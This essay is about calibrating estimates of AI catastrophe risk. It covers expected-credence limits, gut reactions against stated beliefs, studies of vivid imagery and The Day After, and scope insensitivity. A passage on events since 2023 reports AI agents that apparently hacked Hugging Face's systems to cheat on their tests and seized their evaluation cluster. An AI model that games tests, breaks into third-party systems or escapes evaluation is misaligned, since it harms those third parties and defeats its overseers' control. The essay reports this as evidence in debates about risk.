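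Carlsmith explains that it can be reasonable to predict the direction in which you will change your mind, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. They shouldn't move to 100% now, because there is a 1% chance that they will drop to zero. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall balance, so their expected confidence after reading the paper is still 99% (0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%).

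This balance limits how far a credence is likely to rise. Let p be today's credence, and q the chance that it will later be at least x times as high. The later credence can't be below zero, so its expected value is at least q × xp. That expected value equals p, so q × xp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x. A person should think their credence has at most a 50% chance of doubling and at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold.

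A reader who posted a similar proof under the essay noticed that the limit doesn't seem to apply to falls. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 10% might have a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The weighted average is still 10%, even though the chance of halving is above 50%. But the limit applies to falls indirectly, because a fall in the probability of doom is a rise in the probability of avoiding it.

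This indirect limit is severe for people who are almost sure of doom. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance. Dropping to 99% later would raise their credence in survival a hundredfold, so they should now put the chance of that drop at 1% or less. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard a worried person say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. That position is incoherent under the rule, because if seeing something would raise the estimate of doom, looking for it and not seeing it must lower the estimate.

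### Which way worry should move

Evidence usually leads towards the truth, so someone who thinks doom unlikely should generally expect to worry less as the years pass. If they privately expect to worry more, their current estimate of the risk may be too low. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself sooner whether he expected to worry more.

There are exceptions. In one of his examples, a boat passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there isn't, there will be a sign one mile ahead saying so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill. The passenger's chance of dying is therefore 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. For a rise by a factor of 1.25, the limit is 1/1.25, or 80%, which is exactly the chance in this example.

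Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be survivable is in a similar position, and can expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches. This reasoning holds only if they can't learn well beforehand how dangerous it will be, just as the passenger must be unable to judge the waterfall's size by its sound from upstream. It also justifies only a modest increase in worry. A passenger whose estimate jumps from 10% to 50% after missing the sign has either noticed something else or never believed the 10%.

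### The distant gut and the losing bet

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, a model that OpenAI had not yet built. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If they could meet such a model today, they would put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it turned out unimpressive, they would put it at 10%. But in 2023 the model is only an idea and arouses little fear, so they guess 20% for the "scary smart" case instead of 50%.

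| How the person judges the "scary smart" case | Doom if scary smart (80% likely) | Doom if not (20% likely) | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they would on meeting the model | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| From a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The overall figures are 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. A person who states 18% but will go to 50% when they meet the model breaks the limit on rises, because a rise from 18% to 50% should have at most a 36% chance of happening and theirs has an 80% chance.

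They would also accept a losing bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom happens, and assume the holder could collect. In 2023 the person agrees to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 proves scary smart. They expect to value it at $20 in that case, so the deal looks like a $10 profit. But when GPT-6 does prove scary smart, their probability of doom rises to 50%, and the ticket they must sell for $30 is worth $50 to them. A buyer who predicted this could then offer it back for $45. The person would accept and lose $15 whether or not doom came.

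As one reader of the essay objected, nobody has to accept a suspicious bet. But the bet only makes an inconsistency visible, and the same inconsistency can affect choices people can't avoid. One such choice, which Carlsmith mentions, is how much to work on making AI safe. Someone who chose a career when they put the risk of catastrophe at 18% may regret the choice once their estimate reaches 50%, even though they had thought the model that changed their mind was 80% likely.

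Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report he had put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced, goal-directed AI by then at 65%. Since almost all of the risk came from such systems, his figures implied a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if they were built. Carlsmith realised that if he actually faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be much more than 8% scared. He soon more than doubled his overall estimate. Others had objected to the 5% figure without appealing to feelings. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report clear and well reasoned but thought 5% was much too low.

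### Whether to trust the later, frightened self

Either number could be wrong. The person at 18% could fix the inconsistency by raising today's conditional estimate from 20% to 50%, or by deciding that 50% would be an overreaction and resolving to stay near 20% when the model arrives.

Carlsmith accepts that the second repair is sometimes right. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because nothing they learn in the cabin is evidence about the plane's safety. The expected-credence rule applies only to future beliefs that a person expects to form by responding well to evidence.

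He tends to trust his later self about AI, because that self will have seen more. He also trusts people who are close to an event to understand what it means, so he would ask a soldier on the ground what a casualty is, even if a journalist had the accurate count. This comparison is weak support for trusting his later estimate, because p(doom) is a probability, and the soldier knows better how bad a death is but not how likely the next one is. The experiments on emotion also found that fear tends to raise estimates of risk, so some of the later increase could come from fear.

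Raising the probability of doom from 20% to 50% moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, which takes evidence four times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Learning that the model is scary smart can't justify the increase, because the person already assumed that when they settled on 20%. They would have to learn something else on meeting it. Seeing it deceive its makers, for example, might be enough. If they would see only what they had predicted, either the 20% or the 50% is a mistake, and they have to go back to the argument to find out which.

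Carlsmith argues that a person who would defer to a more frightened future self should also defer to a calmer one. But he notes that people can also react too little to what they see up close. They get used to things quickly, and a machine that passes a programming interview can seem harmless just because the setting is ordinary. His advice is only about what to believe, and he warns that dwelling on horrors can harm mood and motivation.

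Another objection in the comments is that an imagined future self provides no new information. The present self does all the reasoning, so it might as well examine the arguments directly. The objection is right about where the reasoning happens, but people may not examine an argument one case at a time unless something prompts them to. Imagining a later reaction is useful when it makes someone ask a conditional question they had been answering vaguely or not at all, such as how dangerous a given machine would be if it existed.

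### Whether anyone can state a tiny probability

The limit on how far an estimate can be expected to rise most restricts people whose estimates are very low. Carlsmith uses the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of the probability of doom, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 0.01% chance to it ever reaching 0.2%, which is ten thousand times higher, and at most a one in 50,000 chance to it ever reaching 1%. If they also think the next model will more likely than not be very impressive, their estimate should still be below 0.00004% after they see such a model. Few people who call the risk negligible are that confident that they will never become slightly worried.

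Thorstad has since called his figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating the risk is methodologically sound, and Carlsmith suspects that this doubt matters more to their disagreement than the number does. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) expresses a similar distrust of figures that seem precise and calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe.

Carlsmith concedes part of this. He imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then correct themselves to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. By the rule, they should have thought such a rise almost impossible a second earlier. But they never had a worked-out set of beliefs about potatoes and how those beliefs might change, so the rule doesn't apply. Carlsmith thinks AI risk is different enough for rough numbers to be worth debating.

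Even rough numbers can swing from day to day. Carlsmith reports days when he can't see how things could go well, and others when the argument for doom sounds oddly specific. A comment under his essay cites a 2021 result by the economist Ned Augenblick that helps to judge such swings. If a person updates correctly, the squared changes in their credence should add up, on average, to the reduction in their uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). Someone who goes from 10% to 40% on a bad day and back to 10% the next has squared changes of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but their uncertainty has not fallen. If this keeps happening, they are responding to something besides new evidence.

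Bad moods are one possible cause. Another, which Grace suggested to Carlsmith, is that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time and base their answer on that part. If so, the average of a person's answers over several days should represent their view better than any single day's answer.

An old estimate may have been wrong, so a large change from it can still be justified. If someone once said 0.00002% and now, on reflection, believes 20%, Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and move, rather than settle on something lower because such a large rise should have been nearly impossible. The rule is also hard to use for correcting other people. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* points out that people rarely share their full models, so outsiders can seldom tell how far someone ought to have moved.

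### When a calm gut has noticed something

Carlsmith never tells people to ignore their gut reactions, and he thinks those who do may be trying to get past important defences. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), describes a respected professional who found poverty and animal suffering motivating at gut level, but not existential risk, which they worked on. Cotton-Barratt considers existential risk one of the top priorities of our time. He still goes further than Carlsmith and would encourage such a person to put their doubts into words, see what they then think, and discuss or publish the result.

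He gives two main reasons. First, people who use an argument to override their gut reactions are unlikely to keep track of what matters in the many small decisions of a working day. Second, their doubts are useful to others. If a doubt points to a real flaw, everyone benefits from hearing it. If it doesn't, many people probably share it and would benefit from seeing someone work through it.

Cotton-Barratt agrees that people should be unusually reluctant to trust their gut reactions about existential catastrophe before hearing the arguments. But nobody has experienced such a catastrophe, so people learn about it entirely through explicit arguments. He thinks this leads them to forget that they may know something relevant that they can't yet express. One reader replied with a numbered list of sceptical points, such as that an AI takeover need not kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt welcomed the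 list but added that a doubt needn't be so crisp to deserve attention. The reader agreed, and said that in practice he engages with many arguments and then checks his gut reaction.

Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt differ mainly over how much a person's calm tells us about whether a danger is real. As an invented example, suppose a person would feel calm about an abstract danger 90% of the time if the argument for it were sound, and 95% of the time if it were flawed. Their calm should then lower a 10% estimate that the danger is real only to 9.5%. Now suppose a field epidemiologist would feel calm about a cluster of cases 20% of the time if it were dangerous, and 80% of the time if it were not. Their calm should lower a 10% estimate to 2.7%. For AI doom, the first pair of numbers is probably closer to the truth, because no one has had the feedback that trains intuition.

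Cotton-Barratt's advice still holds, because a reaction that is weak evidence can still be worth an afternoon's investigation. The investigation may also uncover a disagreement about what is worth saving, rather than a doubt about probability. One anonymous commenter, who worked on reducing animal suffering, had talked to about a dozen people in AI safety and still felt no pull towards the field. On reflection, the commenter doubted that a future governed by present human values would be good for animals, a doubt that no evidence about AI systems would settle.

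Other readers worried about the downsides of airing doubts. One compared it to screaming and hitting things to get rid of anger, which doesn't work, and suggested that people just remind themselves that such doubts are normal. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, someone who works full time on existential risk wrote that most people in the field spend too little time on such questions, while some are paralysed by them. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* describes the opposite impulse, to silence gut-level objections because the logic checks out, and reports that this "hasn't been very productive".

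### What has happened since 2023

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith puts the probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future in the double digits. His gut plays little role in his account of why he has become more worried. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making very advanced AI safe, and this detailed work left him more pessimistic.

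The pattern he predicted appeared again in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. They also took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones for the first time* (2026), someone who works for an AI safety organisation writes that their p(doom) had been 5% to 15%, chosen by feel, but that they had not really believed anything extreme would happen. After the incident, they considered a serious loss of control the default outcome unless society responds.

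This case fits Carlsmith's diagnosis only in part. The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to break out during an evaluation, so the incident was real evidence and a large change of mind was reasonable. Someone who already thought such an event very likely had much less to learn from it.

Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes a more physical reaction. Its writer felt shaken on first hearing of the incident and spent the evening curled up. Later disclosures showed that the incident was worse than people had known. People are more likely to write about an alarm that turned out to be justified than about one that came to nothing, so this account is weak evidence that gut reactions anticipate the facts. Breakthrough Journal saw little evidence that the agents in the same incident had acted of their own volition, though it still saw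 cause for concern.

Some people have changed their minds one premise at a time. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes moving from optimism to extreme concern, and gives the old belief on each topic, the reasons for it and what changed. The post *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why* revises an earlier estimate claim by claim. Its writer became less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, because capable systems had done things they admitted were wrong, but more confident that people could spot and stop a dangerous system. An overall feeling of alarm could not have shown these two changes separately. *My AI vibes are shifting* instead lists reasons for feeling safer, including that revenue spread over many companies makes the largest training runs harder to justify.

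### Telling the causes of a mismatch apart

The arguments and reports above suggest four likely reasons why someone might state a substantial risk but feel calm. Each would lead the person to notice different things, but nobody appears to have tested these predictions in an experiment.

| Cause | What the person would notice | What to do with the stated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No concrete image | A plausible, detailed scenario brings worry although no premise has changed. They feel just as calm about other distant things that they accept. | Keep it |
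| Weak argument | The doubt returns at the same step, in good moods and bad, and a vivid scenario does not remove it. | Lower it if the flaw is real |
| Avoidance | They put off reading, change the subject and accept reassurance without checking it. | Work it out again, since they may have chosen it for comfort |
| Borrowed alarm | They can't rebuild the number from reasons, and it moves when their colleagues' numbers move. | Rebuild it, or treat it openly as other people's view |

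Avoidance is easy to confuse with doubt about a weak argument, because people object in both cases. When someone answers the objection, a person with a real doubt raises their estimate of the risk or explains why the answer fails, while a person who is avoiding the subject finds a new objection and keeps the same estimate. Avoidance can also look like having no mental image of the catastrophe, but a person who only lacks an image will usually read a detailed scenario to the end, whereas a person who is avoiding the subject will find a reason to stop.

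A person can test whether they have merely adopted other people's alarm by writing out the case for it from memory, without looking up anyone's estimate. They may have forgotten an important condition. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Someone who remembers only "Christiano says 50%" has turned a conditional estimate into an overall one. Deferring to experts can still be sensible, but it isn't surprising if someone who adopts a number without the reasons behind it feels nothing about it.

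Alarm can also spread as a feeling. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but works among frightened people may feel dread that their own reasoning doesn't support. If the dread comes from those people, it should fade after a few weeks away from them, while the estimate stays the same.

A gap between gut belief and stated belief can have more than one cause at once. The person who felt AI risk "in my bones" after the Hugging Face incident blames their earlier calm on a lack of technical understanding and a wish for an "emotionally tolerable position". That wish may also have shaped their earlier estimate of 5% to 15%, so the estimate deserves as much suspicion as the calm.

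## Making a distant risk feel real

If someone is persuaded that a danger is real but stays calm because they can't picture it, they can try imagining it in detail. In one exercise for AI risk, they close their eyes and imagine being in their own living room. They notice the light and the sofa, and greet their friends by name as they arrive for a party. Then they imagine that a machine has activated a virus everyone was already carrying, and watch their friends collapse one by one. The exercise works because it is painful, so people who already lose sleep over AI risk would do better to skip it.

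Written scenarios are a gentler way to make a risk feel real. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, leads readers step by step from current systems to much more powerful ones. Films and novels add characters whose fate an audience cares about, but a film about an AI agent mostly shows what a screenwriter thought would frighten people. Unlike scenarios and fiction, first-hand contact with the technology provides evidence as well as images, because someone who works with an AI agent for a week learns something about what it can do.

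### Why nuclear war and disease are easier to picture

People seem to imagine an unfamiliar danger by drawing on memories of something similar. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020, when COVID was new. Respondents estimated how many of 1,000 infected people would die. The median answer was 33 and the mean 86, while scientists at the time put the figure near 7. People who had been in hospital during the past year for a reason other than COVID gave a mean of 118, compared with 79 for the rest. Few of them could have learned much about the new virus from their stay, but they had memories of being in hospital to draw on when they imagined the disease.

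Memories can also make a risk feel less real. Respondents aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying if infected with COVID at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. The oldest group, aged 69 and over, put their chance at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people had survived many troubles unlike COVID, and that these came to mind instead.

People can draw on photographs and history to imagine nuclear war. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that schoolchildren learn about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that in 1983 many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Yet in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans pictured nuclear war mostly in the abstract. In one telephone survey,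 abstract phrases such as "utter destruction" outnumbered concrete details by about two to one. Respondents also described ruined buildings more than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima speak almost entirely of human misery.

Nobody has memories of an AI takeover to draw on. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* offer images, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that their killer robots and charismatic heroes make audiences think the whole subject is fiction. In the living-room exercise, the AI kills people with a virus instead of robots. This makes the end of the story vivid, but most sceptics already accept that a deadly virus would be terrible. The exercise gives them no information about whether an AI would release one, which is what they doubt.

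### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the victory, but this made no further difference. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' forecasts of its record did not differ.

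Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, attribute the direction of the effect to how easily people can form the image. Research on ease of recall has replicated poorly, which is a reason for some caution about their explanation. If it is right, someone who tries and fails to picture an AI catastrophe may feel reassured for no good reason.

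The most detailed experiment, reported in *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), concerned ordinary life. Thirty students in Boston listed people, places and objects they knew. A computer combined these at random, and the students imagined a happy, unhappy or neutral encounter for each of 90 combinations. The next day they imagined half of the scenes three more times, then imagined every scene once more and rated its plausibility on a five-point scale.

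| Kind of scene | Plausibility, imagined once that day | Plausibility, imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unhappy | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increase in plausibility was statistically significant for happy and unhappy scenes but not for neutral ones. At first the students found emotional scenes less plausible than neutral ones, but repetition removed the difference, even though they had learned nothing new about their friends. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in emotional arousal, with a correlation of 0.59, though a correlation across 30 people can't show that arousal was the cause.

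Plausibility is not the same as probability, and an argument with a friend in a café is very different from a nuclear war. Still, people who work on catastrophic risks may imagine the same disaster hundreds of times. If repeated imagining has the same effect on them, the disaster will come to seem more plausible even when they learn nothing new about it.

### How detail can mislead

A vivid scenario needs details, and each detail that has to come true makes the scenario less probable. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A alone, a principle Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. People break the rule when the combined story fits their idea of how things happen better than its parts do.

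The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes two groups of forecasters during the Cold War. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

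An example with invented numbers shows why an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Suppose an invasion had a 2% chance and would lead to a suspension half the time. The chance of both would be 1%. Suppose also that, without an invasion, relations would have a 0.5% chance of being suspended. That adds 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.49%, so the chance of a suspension for any reason would be 1.49%, compared with 1% for the more detailed story.

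The second group can reasonably be defended, because the mention of Poland may have reminded them of a likely cause that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low. The two sets of estimates still can't both be right, but a detailed story can improve a forecast by showing how the outcome could happen. A reader who learns of a likely cause from an AI scenario should raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe in general, but give that scenario a lower probability than catastrophe in general.

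Long scenarios should be assigned especially low probabilities. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. But this doesn't make the outcome improbable, because other scenarios may lead to it too.

Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, also makes people think the event is more likely. *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In the standard example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but the longer one reminds people of particular diseases.

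In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking a description by listing examples of what it covers usually increases its support. Suppose that, for someone, "a global catastrophe this century" has a support of 1 and "no global catastrophe" a support of 9, and that listing examples of either one doubles its support.

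| What the person has unpacked | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Catastrophe, into nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, runaway AI or anything else | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| No catastrophe, into a century of arms control, of tense peace or of any other survivable kind | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Both outcomes | 2 | 18 | 10% |

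The person has the same evidence about the world in every row. Someone who reads about risks all day is usually in the position described in the second row, because the literature describes ways the world could end far more often than ways it could carry on. That doesn't prove that 18% is too high, since the person may have forgotten about engineered pandemics before listing disasters. But an estimate made after listing only disasters isn't comparable with one made after listing neither disasters nor ways the world could carry on.

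### What *The Day After* changed

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Researchers ran dozens of studies on the film, making it the best natural test of whether vivid images of a catastrophe change how people judge it.

According to Fiske, the film's clearest effect was that people thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks, whether or not they had watched it. They imagined a bleaker aftermath and became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival. Some studies also found that they worried more. The film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought a nuclear war was, or on their views about arms control and defence spending. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had also found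 more anxiety and no change in policy views.

Researchers disagree about whether watching *The Day After* changed how likely people thought nuclear war was. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found that estimates of the probability of nuclear war changed, along with feelings, intentions and expectations of survival. They describe the reactions as depressive because people felt less able to help prevent a war and had less desire to survive one. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed people nationwide by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it. They found no transformation in views of nuclear war or armaments, and were surprised that support for President Reagan rose.

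Self-selection can't account for changes among people who never saw the film. News coverage and conversation are the more likely cause, and they would have conveyed both emotion and information. Viewers could reasonably have learned something about the aftermath, such as how quickly hospitals would run out of supplies, even though the film was a drama. But it offered almost no evidence about whether a war would start, so any change in viewers' estimates of that risk probably came from emotion, the extra attention, or other news that month. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared. Researchers comparing surveys over months have to separate the film's effect from that decline.

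Studies from the time found that the film *The Day After* made viewers think about nuclear war and picture it in more detail, but most researchers could find no effect on what viewers wanted their government to do. This is a smaller effect than Trippenbach and colleagues claim when they say the film affected public opinion and policy.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

The closest thing to a controlled test for AI risk is an experiment Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or if they escape control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

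The fear article raised perceptions of existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. When people rated the risk on a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the fear article called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share of fear article readers who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The pattern was the same when people estimated how likely a catastrophe was within five or ten years. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

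All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences among them, although the average was highest for the hope article. The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more inclined to read and talk about the subject.

Random assignment rules out self-selection as an explanation for the differences, but it doesn't separate emotion from evidence, because the articles differed in content as well as tone. Only the people who read about serious efforts to make AI safe were given a reason to lower their estimates. In Roniger's analysis, fear appears to be the main mechanism, but she measured it after people had read the article, and those who found the dangers convincing would naturally report more fear. She also used only one article of each kind,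 so some other feature of the writing could have mattered. She urges caution about the results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. A useful next experiment would give two groups the same facts and vary only how vividly the article describes them.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book event with Nate Soares, the critic of Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

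The survey asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven bands and these figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% bands, so the median could only move in a jump. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

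| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Self-selection helps to explain why the audience's initial answers were so high. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, though that question didn't assume unimpeded development. Self-selection can't by itself explain why the same people changed their answers during the evening, although those who stayed to complete the second survey may have liked the talk more than those who didn't.

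The larger shift among newcomers could mean that people were responding to evidence, since newcomers hear more that is new to them, but it could also mean that newcomers were easier to sway. Kestin and Soares note that people also became more confident in their answers, and take this as a sign that they genuinely updated their views, but a stirring speaker can have the same effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher figures. Without a comparison group or a later survey, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments or whether it lasted.

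### Extinction against nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages about AI would get people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition, and which would make them least likely. The messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

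The paper explains the result with three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unrelated to their own experience. It acknowledges that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. A simpler possible explanation is that respondents thought AI was much more likely to take jobs than to kill everyone, and chose accordingly. Messages about jobs and children also did better when they stated a risk plainly than when they told an emotional story.

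The test recorded which messages people preferred, not whether their beliefs changed. Emotion and evidence they already had could both have shaped their choices, and a person could rank the extinction message last and still have found it frightening or believed all of it. Self-selection is a smaller problem than at Harvard, because the respondents came from online survey panels and had not sought out a talk about extinction.

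### How to use vivid images safely

These experiments suggest some precautions for anyone who wants to feel a risk without letting the feeling determine their estimate, though nobody appears to have tested them together. The easiest is to write down the estimate and the main reasons for it before watching the film or reading the scenario. Without a record, the person can't tell later how much their estimate changed, or why.

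Someone who imagines a catastrophe should also imagine the good outcome, in as much detail and as many times. In Szpunar and Schacter's Boston experiment, students found happy scenes more plausible too after imagining them repeatedly. According to support theory, unpacking both outcomes into specific possibilities can cancel the effect of unpacking only one. A vague hope that things will be fine is less vivid than a burning city, so the person might picture a radar station reporting incoming missiles, an officer who notices that the report makes no sense, a call between two leaders, and an ordinary Tuesday afterwards. The effects may not cancel exactly, since repetition in the Boston experiment raised ratings by 0.50 points for unhappy scenes and 0.34 for happy ones.

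After watching a film that makes a risk feel real, it helps to wait before estimating that risk, and a month is a reasonable delay. The extra attention to nuclear war that followed *The Day After* faded over several weeks, and the worry lasted at least two weeks, so an estimate made the next morning would mostly reflect the film.

When the person estimates again, they should list what they have learned since the first estimate. Suppose they began at 5% and now feel that the chance of nuclear war is 15%. That moves the odds from 1:19 to 3:17, which requires evidence more than three times as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. A newly lapsed treaty or a route to war they had never considered might justify part of the increase, but an actor's burned face justifies none of it. If they could have predicted that any such film would raise their estimate, the expected-credence rule implies that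 the predictable part of the rise was not a response to evidence.

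## Judging how bad a catastrophe would be

Someone who has put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war at 3% and has made that war feel real still has to judge how bad it would be. A war that kills ten million people and one that kills everybody would both be terrible, but a government choosing between precautions has to tell them apart. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi wrote that he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could discuss with detachment the destruction of whole cities in a nuclear war. He explained, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) quotes him to illustrate psychic numbing, in which people grow indifferent as the number of victims rises.

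### How feeling responds to numbers

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity is a survey in which three groups of people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds drowning in uncovered oil ponds. According to the essay *Scope Insensitivity*, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by 10%. The essay suggests that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue more generally in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that people who name a sum for a public cause are expressing an attitude in dollars rather than an economic preference.

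Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, compared valuing by feeling with valuing by calculation. People who relied on feeling responded to whether there was anything to save, but hardly to how much there was. Those who saw photographs of pandas did not give significantly more to help four than to help one. People who calculated responded more steadily to amounts. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, records one repeat, with mixed results. The repeat found the expected pattern when people valued music books or cash, but the effect accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their answers.

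Economists who use such surveys to price environmental damage disagree that people are generally insensitive to scope. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames answers that barely change with scope on poor survey design, such as vague descriptions or promises that respondents don't believe. As evidence against general insensitivity, he cites more than 30 tests that compared separate groups. He also rechecked a famous claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than those in one small area. The original graph showed that they would pay about 50% more.

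Carson points out that economic theory requires people to be willing to pay more for a larger amount of a good, but doesn't specify how much more. That defends the answers of a respondent with a limited budget for lakes. The defense doesn't apply to judging how bad deaths are, because anyone who thinks every life counts equally has to accept that a hundred times as many deaths are a hundred times as bad.

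Slovic compares numbing to the way the senses work. In many experiments, the perceived strength of a stimulus grows as a power of its actual strength:

perceived strength = (actual strength)<sup>β</sup>

If β is 0.5, as some studies of brightness have found, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Nobody has established a value of β for feelings about death. If it were also 0.5, the deaths of 6.4 billion people would feel 80,000 times as bad as one death, and the deaths of all 8 billion about 89,000 times as bad, so the last 1.6 billion deaths would add little to the horror.

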